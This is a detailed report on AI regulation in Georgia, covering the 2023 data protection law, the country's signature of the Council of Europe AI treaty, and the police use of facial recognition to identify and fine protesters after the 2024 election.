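# AI governance in Georgia: the Council of Europe treaty, data protection law and alignment with the European Union

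## Georgia's EU candidacy and its 2023 data protection law

Georgia is a country of just under four million people in the South Caucasus, on the eastern shore of the Black Sea. It borders Russia to the north and Turkey, Armenia and Azerbaijan to the south. The Georgian Dream party has governed it since 2012. Two European organisations with similar names have strongly influenced Georgia's rules on artificial intelligence. The Council of Europe, based in Strasbourg, is a human rights organisation of 46 states, and Georgia has been a member since 1999. The Council works largely through treaties that each member may choose whether to join. The European Union is a separate and much more closely integrated union of 27 states, with its own legislation. Georgia is not a member, and a country that wants to join must first align its laws with the EU's.

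Georgia applied to join the EU in March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 17 June the European Commission, the EU's executive, advised that Georgia should deal with 12 priorities before becoming a candidate, as the legal news service DataGuidance reported. One of these concerned the independence and resources of the country's data protection regulator. On 23 June Georgia received a "European perspective", a formal acknowledgement that it could one day join, according to the Commission's *Georgia 2024 Report* (2024). EU leaders granted it candidate status in December 2023.

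Pawel Herczynski (2025), the EU's ambassador in Tbilisi, said in *Speech by the EU Ambassador Pawel Herczynski at the Press Conference* that an applicant commits to aligning its institutions and laws with EU norms and accepts a yearly examination by the Commission. The Commission considered Georgia's accession process effectively suspended from spring 2024, the news outlet Sakartvelos Ambebi reported. By November 2025, the Commission was calling Georgia "a candidate country in name only", as quoted in Caucasus Watch's *EU Commission on Georgia* (2025). The Georgian Foreign Ministry called the negative assessments groundless and biased.

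Georgia had no statute on artificial intelligence. Its main binding rules on automated systems were in the *Law of Georgia on Personal Data Protection*, which Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023, after Georgia applied for EU membership and before it became a candidate. The law does not use the term "artificial intelligence", but unless an exclusion applies, it covers software that scores, ranks or recognises identifiable people, because such software processes their personal data.

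### Origins and entry into force

The law's purpose, under Article 1, is to protect fundamental rights and freedoms, including privacy, in the processing of personal data. It was modelled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The explanatory note to the bill gives two main reasons for following the GDPR. First, Georgia's Association Agreement with the EU committed it to matching the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which the GDPR had since replaced. Second, the GDPR also binds firms outside the EU that offer goods or services there, so Georgian companies selling to EU customers would gain from having the same standard at home.

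The law's drafters compared an early version with the GDPR in a table of compliance, marking the definition of profiling as fully compliant and the list of exclusions as partly compliant. *Data Protection in Georgia*, by the law firm DLA Piper, also describes the definitions as broadly aligned with the GDPR's.

Most of the law, including the rules on automated decisions and biometric data, took effect on 1 March 2024. The duties to assess risks in advance and to appoint data protection officers followed on 1 June 2024, because the drafters wanted to give organisations extra time for entirely new obligations. Article 90 also sets 1 January 2025 as the start date for a clause on sharing sensitive data to protect children at risk, but a later paragraph of the same article delays that clause until 1 January 2027.

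Article 88 exempts programs developed before 1 March 2024 from the duty to build in data protection by design, unless their owners have since significantly updated them and can comply without unreasonable expense.

### Automated decisions under Article 19

Article 19 applies most directly to AI. It lets people refuse a decision "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

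The word "solely" is the main limit on the scope of Article 19. If a clerk signs off whatever the software recommends, the organisation can argue that a human made the decision and that Article 19 does not apply. The law has no test for whether the clerk gave the case any thought. The effect on the person must also be serious, such as a refused loan or a withdrawn benefit, so a film recommendation would not qualify. Article 3 defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal characteristics, for instance to predict someone's work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or movements. This definition covers much of the predictive AI that organisations apply to individuals.

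An organisation may nevertheless decide by profiling alone if:

- the person has explicitly consented;
- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with that person;
- a law provides for it, or a regulation issued under powers that a law delegates.

Even then, the organisation must take appropriate protective measures if the person asks, including involving a human in the decision, hearing the person's point of view and allowing a challenge. Under the Georgian original, the organisation must involve a human except where a law or regulation provides for the automated decision. The official English translation reverses this by tying human involvement to decisions that a law provides for. Someone whom a state system turns down under such a regulation can therefore object and appeal, but cannot use Article 19 to insist that an official look at the case.

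Article 13 gives people the right to an explanation. Anyone may ask an organisation, free of charge, what decision its automated processing produced about them, what logic was involved and what results to expect. The organisation has 10 working days to answer and can take up to 10 more in special cases.

Article 22 of the GDPR contains the same basic right and the same three exceptions as Article 19 of the Georgian law. Under the GDPR, however, a law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards. Article 19 has no such condition, so a Georgian ministry with delegated powers could authorise an automated system by regulation without including any safeguards. But Article 19 also lets people state their view and contest a decision even when a law authorises it, whereas the GDPR spells out those rights only for decisions based on a contract or consent.

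The GDPR requires organisations to tell people, when collecting their data, that they will make this kind of automated decision. Article 24 of the Georgian law, which lists what organisations must disclose at that point, does not include this requirement. This less visible difference may matter more in practice, because people who do not know that a decision was automated have little reason to ask how it was made.

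Article 19 has a stricter rule for special categories of data, such as ethnicity, political views, health, and biometric data used to identify someone. Automated decisions may use this data only with written consent, to protect substantial public interests, or for certain state purposes, including policing, migration control and responding to administrative offences. The GDPR has no policing ground because it does not cover police work, which EU states regulate under a separate directive.

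### When an impact assessment is compulsory

An impact assessment is a written study of the risks that a use of data poses to people, which the organisation carries out before it starts. Article 31 makes one compulsory whenever there is a high probability of a threat to fundamental rights, given the technology, the data and the purpose. It is also compulsory, with no need to estimate probabilities, if the organisation:

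- makes fully automated decisions with legal, financial or other significant consequences for people;
- processes special categories of data about a large number of people;
- systematically monitors people's behaviour on a large scale in places of public gathering.

A "large number" means at least 3 percent of the population at the last census, or a little over 110,000 people. A clinic chain or a mid-sized employer with a sensitive database would usually fall short. The rule on automated decisions has no such threshold, so in principle a lender with a few hundred customers has to write an assessment too.

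The document must describe the data, purposes, legal grounds and proportionality of the processing, assess the threats to people's rights and set out the security measures. The organisation has to update it after any substantial change and keep it for at least a year after the processing ends. If the assessment reveals a high risk, the organisation must reduce it substantially and, where necessary, consult the regulator. If no further measure can mitigate the threat, the processing may not go ahead. This is the closest Georgian law comes to banning an AI system, though the organisation itself first judges whether the threat can be mitigated.

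### An example: the refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a consumer loan through her bank's app. The software scores her and rejects the application within seconds, and no employee sees the file.

This is a solely automated decision with a significant effect, so the bank needs one of the three exceptions. It would probably rely on the contract, though it is debatable whether full automation is *necessary* for lending or only cheaper. The bank could instead rely on explicit consent, but under Article 32 it would have to set the consent wording apart from the rest of the application form, and in a dispute it would have to prove that the applicant agreed.

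The applicant can demand:

- a free account, within 10 working days, of the data the bank used, where it came from, who received it and the logic behind the refusal (Article 13);
- the correction of wrong data, such as a debt that she has already repaid, within the same period (Article 15);
- the involvement of a human, a chance to put her side and a way to contest the refusal (Article 19).

The applicant cannot demand the loan. The employee who reviews her case may refuse it again, and Article 19 sets no deadline for the decision. The bank might also try to keep its scoring model secret. Article 21 allows limits on these rights to protect commercial secrets, but only where legislation expressly provides for the limit and the limit is necessary and proportionate. The bank bears the burden of proof.

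The bank must complete its impact assessment before it switches the system on. It must also keep a record of its purposes, the categories of people and data, the recipients, the storage periods and its security measures, and give this to the regulator within three working days of a request (Article 28). Commercial banks must also have a data protection officer, who helps to draw up the assessment and monitors compliance (Article 33). The applicant has no clear right to read the assessment, because Article 31 exempts it from disclosure where this could endanger any of a long list of interests, including the bank's own overriding legitimate interests.

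The case is harder if the bank buys its score from a credit bureau and an employee clicks "refuse" based on that score. In a German case decided on 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Priit Pikamäe, the court's Advocate General (an independent adviser), had already classed the automated calculation of a person's loan prospects as profiling, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *Automated loan processing called profiling by CJEU advocate general*. The ruling does not bind Georgian courts, but it is the obvious one for them to consult because Article 19 closely follows the GDPR's wording.

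### Biometric data

Article 3 defines biometric data as technically processed data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that identify that person or confirm who they are, and lists facial images as an example. Article 9 limits the purposes for which anyone may use such data, and treats two groups of purposes differently.

An organisation may use biometrics for its own activities, for security, to protect property or to prevent leaks of secret information, but only if this is necessary and other means would fail or take disproportionate effort. An employer who wants face scans at the office door, for example, has to explain why key cards would not be enough. The article also allows biometrics for a long list of mostly state purposes, including identity documents, border checks, migration control, the prevention and investigation of crime, prosecution and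 prisons. On the most natural reading, the requirement to rule out other means does not apply to these purposes.

Anyone who uses biometric data must first set out in writing the purpose, the amount of data, the storage period, the rules for storing and destroying them, and how people can protect their rights. Biometric data used for identification also count as a special category, so anyone using them this way also needs a ground under Article 6. For the police, that means a basis in a law, or in a law together with a regulation issued under it.

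Article 6 expressly covers the response to administrative offences, which are minor violations that Georgian law treats separately from crimes. Article 9 does not mention these offences, so the police would have to rely on its closing words about "other cases directly provided for by law". This difference became important when the police began using facial recognition against protesters.

### What the exclusions leave outside the law

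Article 2 exempts some processing from the law entirely. The broadest exemption is for national security (including "economic security"), defence, intelligence and counter-intelligence. If the security service tracks suspected foreign agents with facial recognition, or by sifting messages with a language model, it does not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 13 or write an impact assessment. The same applies to military AI. Article 2 also exempts processing for court proceedings, which would cover software that helps a judge work through a case file.

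These exclusions depend on the purpose, not the institution, so the security service would still have to comply if it used an automated tool to screen job applicants.

The Georgian law covers most data processing by the police, which gives it a wider scope than the GDPR in this area. It does not apply when the police process data that are state secrets to prevent or investigate crime or to keep public order, if the processing is manual or "semi-automated". The English translation wrongly defines semi-automated processing as work done without information technology. In the Georgian text, the term means processing that combines automated and manual means.

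A fully automated system that checks faces against a classified watchlist is subject to the law. If an officer reviews the matches by hand, however, the police could argue that the processing is semi-automated and therefore exempt. Human involvement, which the law treats elsewhere as a safeguard, could therefore remove all the other safeguards. The early draft in the drafters' compliance table listed four exclusions, but not this one.

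Ordinary police systems that comply with the law can still be hard to question. Article 21 allows legislation to restrict Article 19's protections, including the right to an explanation, where exercising them might jeopardise public safety or a criminal investigation. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and the police would have to justify it.

### The regulator's powers

According to DataGuidance, the regulator grew out of the State Inspector's Service, which dated from 2018 and also investigated alleged crimes by law enforcement officers. Parliament abolished that body with fast-track laws on 30 December 2021 and divided its work between two new bodies, one of them the Personal Data Protection Service. The Commission later recommended strengthening the new Service's independence, Georgia Today reported, but the State Audit Office took over the Service's functions on 2 March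 2026.

A person could complain to the Service or to a court. The Service had 10 days to decide what steps to take and two months to finish its review, which it could extend by one month. Time spent waiting for further documents did not count. The Service could order an organisation to block the disputed data in the meantime.

The Service could also inspect any organisation, on its own initiative or at an interested person's request. Its inspectors could enter the premises and demand documents, including those containing bank or state secrets. If they found a violation, the Service could order the organisation to correct it, erase the data or stop the processing. An order to stop was the most serious threat to a company that depended on an automated system, because the company would have to switch the system off. All these orders were binding unless a court overturned them.

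The fines are small. Article 64 and Articles 66 to 87 set them in lari (GEL), at two levels:

| Violation | Public bodies, individuals, non-profits and firms with turnover up to GEL 500,000 | Firms with higher turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Violating one right of a person, such as the right to an explanation | warning or 1,000 | warning or 1,500 |
| Violating two or more rights | warning or 2,000 | warning or 3,000 |
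| No impact assessment where one is compulsory | warning or 2,000 | warning or 3,000 |
| Using special categories of data without a legal ground | warning or 2,000 | warning or 3,000 |
| Disobeying the regulator's order | warning or 1,000 | warning or 2,000 |
| Maximum total in one set of proceedings | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Aggravating circumstances, such as a repeat offence within a year, raise most of these amounts, and mitigating ones can halve them. The most a large bank could pay in one set of proceedings is a little over 7,000 US dollars. Under the GDPR, a company that violates people's rights over automated decisions risks a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine for disobeying the regulator is perhaps the weakest point. A bank that ignored an order to stop using its scoring software would face a fine of GEL 2,000, after which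 the regulator would have to ask a court to make it comply.

There is no well-known decision in which the Service applied Article 19 to an automated system. It is therefore hard to say how much human involvement the Service would have expected before a decision stopped being "solely" automated, or how detailed an explanation of a credit score had to be.

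## Georgia's signature of the Council of Europe AI treaty in September 2024

Georgia signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 5 September 2024, six months after most of its data protection law took effect. Justice Minister Rati Bregadze signed the treaty, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, in Vilnius on the day it opened for signature. Andorra, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union signed the same day, according to the Council of Europe (2024).

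Work on the treaty had begun in 2019. The Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and 11 non-member states negotiated the text, with 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry as observers. The Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, adopted it on 17 May 2024.

The Georgian Justice Ministry called the treaty the first binding international document to balance the use of AI against human rights, according to Agenda.ge's *Georgian Justice Minister signs CoE convention on AI* (2024). Bregadze said the priorities were to bring modern technology into justice and public services and to write rules that keep its use within human rights standards. He also said the ministry would set up a legal centre for AI, according to public broadcaster 1TV's *Georgian Justice Minister signs CoE AI Convention* (2024). Neither outlet gave a date for ratification, the later step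 by which Georgia would agree to be bound.

### What the treaty requires of a state

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers a credit-scoring model or a face-matching program, but not a program that only applies a pension formula written by officials.

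Articles 7 to 13 set out seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. They vary in strictness. On privacy, a state must ensure that effective safeguards exist. On reliability, it must take measures "as appropriate", and on safe innovation the treaty merely calls on it to enable supervised testing of new systems. Article 5 adds a duty to protect democratic processes, including people's fair access to public debate.

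Most of these duties require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so it can rely on laws it already has. According to the explanatory report issued with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), guidance, circulars and other non-binding measures also count, and the drafters did not intend to create new human rights. The report is an aid to reading the treaty, not an authoritative interpretation. Under the report's approach, Georgia could present its 2023 data protection law as its way of carrying out the privacy principle, without passing anything new.

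Articles 14 and 15, on remedies and safeguards, are more specific. If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that there is a record of the system and its use, and that this information reaches authorised bodies and, where appropriate, the people affected. It must be enough for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and they must have an effective way to complain.

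Article 14 of the treaty goes further than Article 19 of Georgia's data protection law. If a welfare officer refuses a benefit because a program has rated the claimant a fraud risk, the officer's signature may take the case outside Article 19. Article 14 would still apply if the program substantially informed the refusal. However, each state may decide what "substantially informed" means and may limit disclosure in the interests of public order or security.

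Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects human rights. The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example. States must also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot on a government website. This does not apply to police operations where telling people would defeat the purpose.

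Under Article 16, states must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must cover a system's whole life and include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Each state must also assess whether to ban or suspend uses that it considers incompatible with those values. Because this decision is left to each state, the treaty does not ban any particular use, such as facial recognition.

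Article 26 of the treaty requires each state to have at least one body that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. The states that ratify will also meet in a Conference of the Parties, and each must report to it within two years of becoming a party and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes between states, but it cannot fine a government or hear an individual's complaint.

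The Conference may also restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership for seriously violating the organisation's principles. This clause could one day apply to Georgia. In June 2026 the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of national parliamentarians, passed a resolution on the country's "democratic backsliding" by 83 votes to five. It called developments there incompatible with Georgia's obligations as a member, according to Georgia Today's *PACE adopts resolution on Georgia, warns of continued democratic backsliding* (2026). Expulsion would need a separate decision by the Committee of Ministers.

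### Companies, the police and national security

The treaty applies in full to AI used by public authorities and by private firms acting on their behalf. It would therefore cover a contractor that ran a face-matching system for the Interior Ministry.

Other private companies come under a looser rule. Article 3(1)(b) requires a state to address the risks their AI creates, but the state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary schemes. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty. For the woman refused a loan by her bank's software, the first option would provide the treaty's protections against the bank. Under the second, Georgia might simply point to its data protection law.

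In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Vladislava Stoyanova, a law scholar at Lund University, links how the treaty covers public and private users to its origins in a Council of Europe negotiation. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a legal commentary from Opinio Juris, criticises the treaty's lack of clarity about companies, given how much AI the private sector develops and deploys.

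The treaty does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use. The exemption for national security is more contested. Under Article 3(2), a state does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whoever carries them out.

Civil society groups had objected to such an exemption during the negotiations. ECNL (2023), a European centre for non-profit law, argued that AI needed no special exemption because human rights treaties already allow states to restrict rights for national security, provided that the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. Opinio Juris calls the final exemption "blanket". That is fair in the sense that a state may leave out the records, risk assessments and independent oversight that the treaty would otherwise require. But the state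 is still bound by other law, because Article 3(2) requires these activities to be consistent with international human rights law and to respect democratic institutions.

According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the treaty covers ordinary policing, including responses to threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. Georgia could not opt out of this when ratifying, because the treaty allows only a reservation for federal states. But Article 3 does not specify who decides when a protest becomes a matter of national security. A government that described demonstrations as an attempted coup could claim the national security exemption for software that identifies the demonstrators, and other states could do little except dispute the claim.

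### What ratification would change in Georgia

*The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an analysis by the Institute for Development of Freedom of Information (IDFI) in Tbilisi, lists the obligations Georgia would take on. Georgia would need an independent supervisory mechanism and a working complaints procedure. It would also have to assess risks repeatedly, take measures to prevent harm, inform affected people, raise public awareness and consult interested groups.

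IDFI's analysis assigns these last two tasks to the supervisory body, but Articles 19 and 20 let the state decide who does them. The analysis also counts the two-year deadline for Georgia's first report from signature, which would have made the report due in September 2026. Under Article 24, the two years start only when Georgia becomes a party, so Georgia has not missed a deadline.

Georgian law already covers part of the list:

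| Treaty duty | Closest existing rule in Georgia | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information with which to contest a decision (Article 14) | Right to an explanation of automated processing | Clear coverage of decisions that officials base largely on software |
| Notice that a person is dealing with AI (Article 15) | None in the data protection law | A notice rule, at least for public services |
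| Risk management (Article 16) | Impact assessments for some uses of personal data | Risks to democracy, and systems that use no personal data |
| Considering bans (Article 16) | Duty to abandon processing if its risks cannot be mitigated | A government review of unacceptable uses |
| Independent oversight (Article 26) | State Audit Office, for data protection | A mandate over the whole treaty and expertise in AI |

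Oversight is probably the hardest of these. When Bregadze signed, the Personal Data Protection Service was the obvious candidate for the role, but the State Audit Office has since taken over its functions. Article 26 does not require a new agency, so Georgia could designate the Audit Office. It would then have to ensure that the office, which mainly checks public spending, could also oversee AI independently, including AI used by the police.

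### What signature alone requires

Georgia signalled its intention to join the treaty by signing it, but did not agree to carry it out, because Article 30 makes the treaty subject to ratification. Until Georgia ratifies the treaty and it enters into force, the country does not have to create an oversight body or offer anyone a remedy under Article 14.

In the meantime, Article 18 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, reproduced by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1980), still obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

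There is a serious case that the Framework Convention could restrain a government that uses facial recognition on protesters, as Georgia's did within months of signing. Its purpose, under Article 1, is to make the use of AI "fully consistent" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In the preamble, the signatories oppose the use of AI for repression, including through "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance". The explanatory report lists surveillance that restricts freedom of assembly among the dangers to democracy. Scanning the faces of peaceful demonstrators to punish them looks like the kind of conduct the treaty is meant to prevent.

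But an act can be contrary to a signed treaty without "defeating" its purpose. If a state signs a treaty to return a painting and then burns the painting, it can no longer comply. A state that misuses facial recognition can still ratify later, stop the practice and comply. If every act contrary to a signed treaty defeated its purpose, signature would have almost the same effect as ratification, and Article 30 would lose much of its point.

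Gragl and Fitzmaurice (2019), in *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, call the duty vague because Article 18 does not define when a state breaches it, and the consequences of a breach are just as unclear. They also examine how the duty fits human rights treaties, which set standards for governments' conduct instead of arranging an exchange between states.

The preamble condemns repressive uses of AI that violate international human rights law, so a critic would also have to show such a violation first. Georgia is already bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and peaceful assembly. A protester can take a claim under that convention to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after trying the Georgian courts. Article 18 would add little if the claim succeeded and could not help if it failed.

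The duty therefore probably does not prohibit police facial recognition, or even every unlawful use of it. It might prohibit acts that are harder to undo, such as giving a foreign government a database of protesters' face templates, because Georgia could not recover the data by complying later. Even then, the likely response would be a diplomatic protest from another signatory.

Georgia has not announced that it no longer intends to join the treaty. In July 2026, President Mikheil Kavelashvili called for international cooperation on AI at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, according to Georgia Today's *Georgian President addresses inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva* (2026). This general support is consistent with remaining a signatory but does not commit Georgia to ratifying the treaty.

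### Ratification status in late 2026

The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU had ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, during a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU does not belong to the Council of Europe, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from its members.

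Georgia had not ratified the treaty, and by early December 2026 there appear to have been no news reports of steps towards ratification in its parliament or of further ratifications elsewhere. Even if four more signatories ratified before the end of the year, the treaty could not enter into force before 1 April 2027. Civil.ge's *Georgia Signed CoE Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights* (2024) reported that the treaty would take effect three months after Georgia ratified it, but Georgia's ratification alone would not be enough.

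Some websites state that the treaty has been in force since November 2025. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) named the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the states that had ratified it. But the Dutch Treaty Database shows that the United Kingdom, Norway and Moldova had only signed, and it does not list France as a separate signatory. *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* (Wahl, 2025), a note by a Max Planck Institute researcher, also recorded signatures but no ratifications on 30 September 2025.

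Georgia had not filed a declaration on private companies either, though it may wait until ratification. Norway chose to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply them through its AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI systems. Ukraine also excluded its Russian-occupied territory while the occupation lasts. Georgia, which does not control Abkhazia or South Ossetia, could make a similar declaration.

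As of late October 2026, three of Georgia's neighbours had also signed the treaty without ratifying it. Moldova signed on the same day as Georgia, Ukraine in May 2025 and Armenia in January 2026.

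## The 2024 political crisis and facial recognition at protests

Georgia held a parliamentary election on 26 October 2024, seven weeks after it signed the treaty. The official count gave Georgian Dream 54 percent of the vote, 13 points more than in an exit poll by the American firm Edison Research, according to Amnesty International's *Anatomy of Repression* (2026). The opposition said the vote was rigged, and most opposition parties refused to take their seats. The European Parliament called for a new election.

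The protests intensified after 28 November, when Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze announced that his government would not seek to open EU accession talks until 2028. More than 80 percent of Georgians supported membership, according to opinion polls cited in AFP's *Georgia cracks down on pro-EU protests with crippling fines* (2025). Crowds gathered every evening outside Parliament on Rustaveli Avenue, Tbilisi's main street. Police used tear gas and water cannon and made hundreds of arrests. Georgia's ombudsman and Amnesty International accused officers of torturing detainees, which the government denied.

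### From fines to prison terms

Police violence brought more people onto the streets, Amnesty found, and the authorities turned to legal penalties. Parliament tightened the protest laws at least five times in little over a year:

| Adopted | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Fine for blocking a road rises from GEL 500 to 5,000, and for organisers from GEL 5,000 to 15,000; ban on face coverings; police may hold people for up to 48 hours to prevent an offence |
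| February 2025 | Maximum detention for administrative offences rises from 15 to 60 days |
| July 2025 | Up to 60 days' detention for people with unpaid fines who commit another protest offence |
| October 2025 | Up to 15 days' detention for blocking a road or covering one's face; up to two years in prison for certain repeat offences |
| December 2025 | Penalties extend to protests on pavements; organisers need the Interior Ministry's permission |

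The new fine for blocking roads was more than twice the average monthly income, according to figures in Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2025). The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, considered the penalties disproportionate. In October 2025, Kobakhidze said that people who blocked the road would "face consequences" and called some of them "agents" and others "sincere fools", according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Tbilisi Protesters Persist Amid Arrests and Fines*.

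### The cameras and the software

The mask ban coincided with a large increase in the number of cameras around Parliament. In December 2024 the Public Safety Command Center, known as 112 after the emergency number it runs, bought 30 cameras that can recognise faces and emotions, according to a Radio Tavisupleba report cited by the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association (GYLA). The cameras were made in China, and their manufacturer advertises that they can estimate a person's age, sex and emotional state, even behind a medical mask.

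By April 2025 more than 40 cameras covered the parliament building and its perimeter, according to IDFI's *Massive Surveillance of Protesters and Inadequate Response* (2025). About 15 of them could turn, tilt and zoom by remote control. Most of the equipment came from Dahua, a Chinese company under US sanctions. Procurement records reviewed by the investigative network OCCRP show that from December 2024 the Interior Ministry and Tbilisi city bought 251 Dahua cameras with facial recognition functions, according to the Democracy Research Institute's *Biometric Surveillance and Tracking in Georgia* (2026). The ministry's national network had 9,822 cameras in April 2026, but this total includes licence-plate readers and ordinary cameras.

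To identify someone from camera footage, software converts the face into a digital template and compares it with templates of known people. The Interior Ministry uses a Russian program called Polyface for this. In early 2025, however, the official position was that only the airport and border checkpoints had facial recognition cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Georgia's surveillance cameras under scrutiny amid anti-government protests*. The Japanese company NEC supplied that border system through an EU-funded programme.

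The most detailed account of Polyface is *Seen and Silenced*, published in June 2026 by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems. It draws on the ministry's tender documents, which record six contracts since 2013 with Papillon, a Moscow company under US, Swiss, Japanese and Ukrainian sanctions. The 2018 contract provided for Russian staff to train the ministry's operators and allowed up to 30 people to use the software at once. The 2024 contract removed that limit. The ministry also asked for a way to search images from social media, and in October 2024 it obtained a perpetual licence. Papillon delivered the latest version in early June 2025, after the mass fines had begun.

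Polyface can access civil registry photographs through a government database, so it could identify people who have never had contact with the police.

### How the police use Polyface

The contracts establish what the ministry bought, but not how officers use it. AlgorithmWatch compared camera footage with the tender documents and Polyface's public documentation, and inferred three possible uses:

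- an operator zooms in on a person and searches for the face in the database;
- the software scans a crowd by itself, pausing on each face until it has a usable image;
- the software alerts staff when a camera sees someone on a watchlist.

There is good evidence that operators follow individuals. GYLA's chair, Nona Kurdovanidze, told a briefing covered by InterPressNews that in a January 2025 video, which the ministry itself submitted to a court, a camera tracks a protester along Rustaveli Avenue and zooms in until the document in the protester's hands is legible. Police reports also describe officers uploading recordings to a "special electronic program" to identify people. The video and reports show live filming and later identification. AlgorithmWatch's claim that operators also search the database while they film is based on what the software can do.

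The evidence for automatic scanning is weaker. In one of AlgorithmWatch's clips, a camera appears to move on its own or semi-automatically, stopping on faces for a few seconds at a time. But IDFI studied about 20 hours of recordings from two cameras and concluded that an operator was controlling them manually. Both findings could be correct, since IDFI studied only those two cameras and published before the June 2025 upgrade. Even automatic movement would not prove that the software is identifying anyone, because at least one Dahua model near Parliament can track people automatically without Polyface.

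Polyface has had a watchlist function since the first purchase in 2013. AlgorithmWatch suggests that a list could include activists, organisers and people with earlier fines, but it does not present such a list or a record of an alert.

AlgorithmWatch also found no confirmation that Russia had accessed Georgian data. It is concerned that Russian law can compel Papillon to cooperate with the security services. That would matter most if the company could connect to the ministry's system or tamper with an update, and AlgorithmWatch presents no evidence of either. Mamuka Mdinaradze, the state minister who coordinates law enforcement, called the allegation "ridiculous" and said Georgia had bought no surveillance technology from Russia since he took up his post, as Kokaia (2026) reported in *Mdinaradze*. His statement does not cover the earlier contracts or the software the ministry already has.

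### One fine, from camera to bank account

Around New Year 2025, a public relations lecturer in her forties, whom AlgorithmWatch calls Nino, attended a protest near Parliament. She knew about the cameras but did not expect them to identify her.

According to IDFI, police in cases like hers ask 112 for the recording "due to official necessity", without citing a legal basis. An officer then runs the image through the special program and signs a report that names the person.

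In mid-March a judge's assistant at Tbilisi City Court phoned Nino to summon her to a hearing. There she saw footage of herself trying to cross a road while other people approached from the opposite side. The authorities accused her of starting a blockade, and she was fined GEL 5,000. The court never sent her the penalty notice, and five months later she lost access to her bank accounts. She raised the money from supporters in half an hour, but it took several weeks to get her accounts back. She then stopped going to the daily protests on Rustaveli Avenue, though she still attended larger marches.

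Other protesters told Amnesty that they had missed the deadline to appeal because nobody had informed them of the fine. Some also had trouble crossing the border or found that the authorities had frozen their public transport cards.

Courts have rarely examined how the police make these identifications. Facial recognition software normally scores how similar two faces are, and someone has to decide what score is high enough to count as a match. *The Regime's Digital Eyes*, a study by the Georgian research institute Gnomon Wise, describes a police officer who told a court that a match was "absolute". When asked whether the program had shown 100 percent, she replied, "Well, we just assume that's the case."

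Even a correct match doesn't show that a person blocked the road, only that they were there. Amiran Kadjaia argued in court that the protest had already closed the road when he joined it, but according to Amnesty, the judge fined him because there was enough space on the pavement. In January 2026 a court sentenced another man, Sandro Megrelishvili, to four days' detention for standing on the pavement. Facial recognition cameras had identified him at a protest on 17 December, days after Parliament extended the penalties to pavements.

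### The number of fines

There is no reliable public total of fines. Fines for blocking roads came to GEL 2 million between November 2024 and 18 March 2025, according to GYLA's figures in InterPressNews' *GYLA*. That would be about 400 fines at the new rate. The opposition party For Georgia gave AFP a much higher figure of more than 6.5 million US dollars in January 2025 alone, or roughly 3,500 fines. AFP did not explain how the party calculated this.

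The ombudsman reported 8,200 alleged offences under the article on protests for all of 2025. Some may have ended in detention or no penalty, so the total amount of fines cannot be calculated from this number. The Interior Ministry and Tbilisi City Court refused to give GYLA and IDFI statistics on protest cases, and none of the published figures separates the cases that involved facial recognition.

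Some protesters owe large sums in fines. The teacher Gota Chanturia received 73 fines for blocking roads between February and September 2025. Amnesty gives the total as GEL 315,000 and Human Rights Watch as GEL 365,000. The Human Rights Watch figure is probably right, because it equals 73 fines of GEL 5,000.

### The effect on turnout

AlgorithmWatch argues that the cameras and software "achieved what physical force alone could not" and broke the protest movement. Its interviews support the narrower claim that surveillance deterred some protesters. Nino stopped going to the daily protests after a camera led to her fine. Tamuna, a student who had protested five times a week, first hid her face and changed her route, then gave up protesting.

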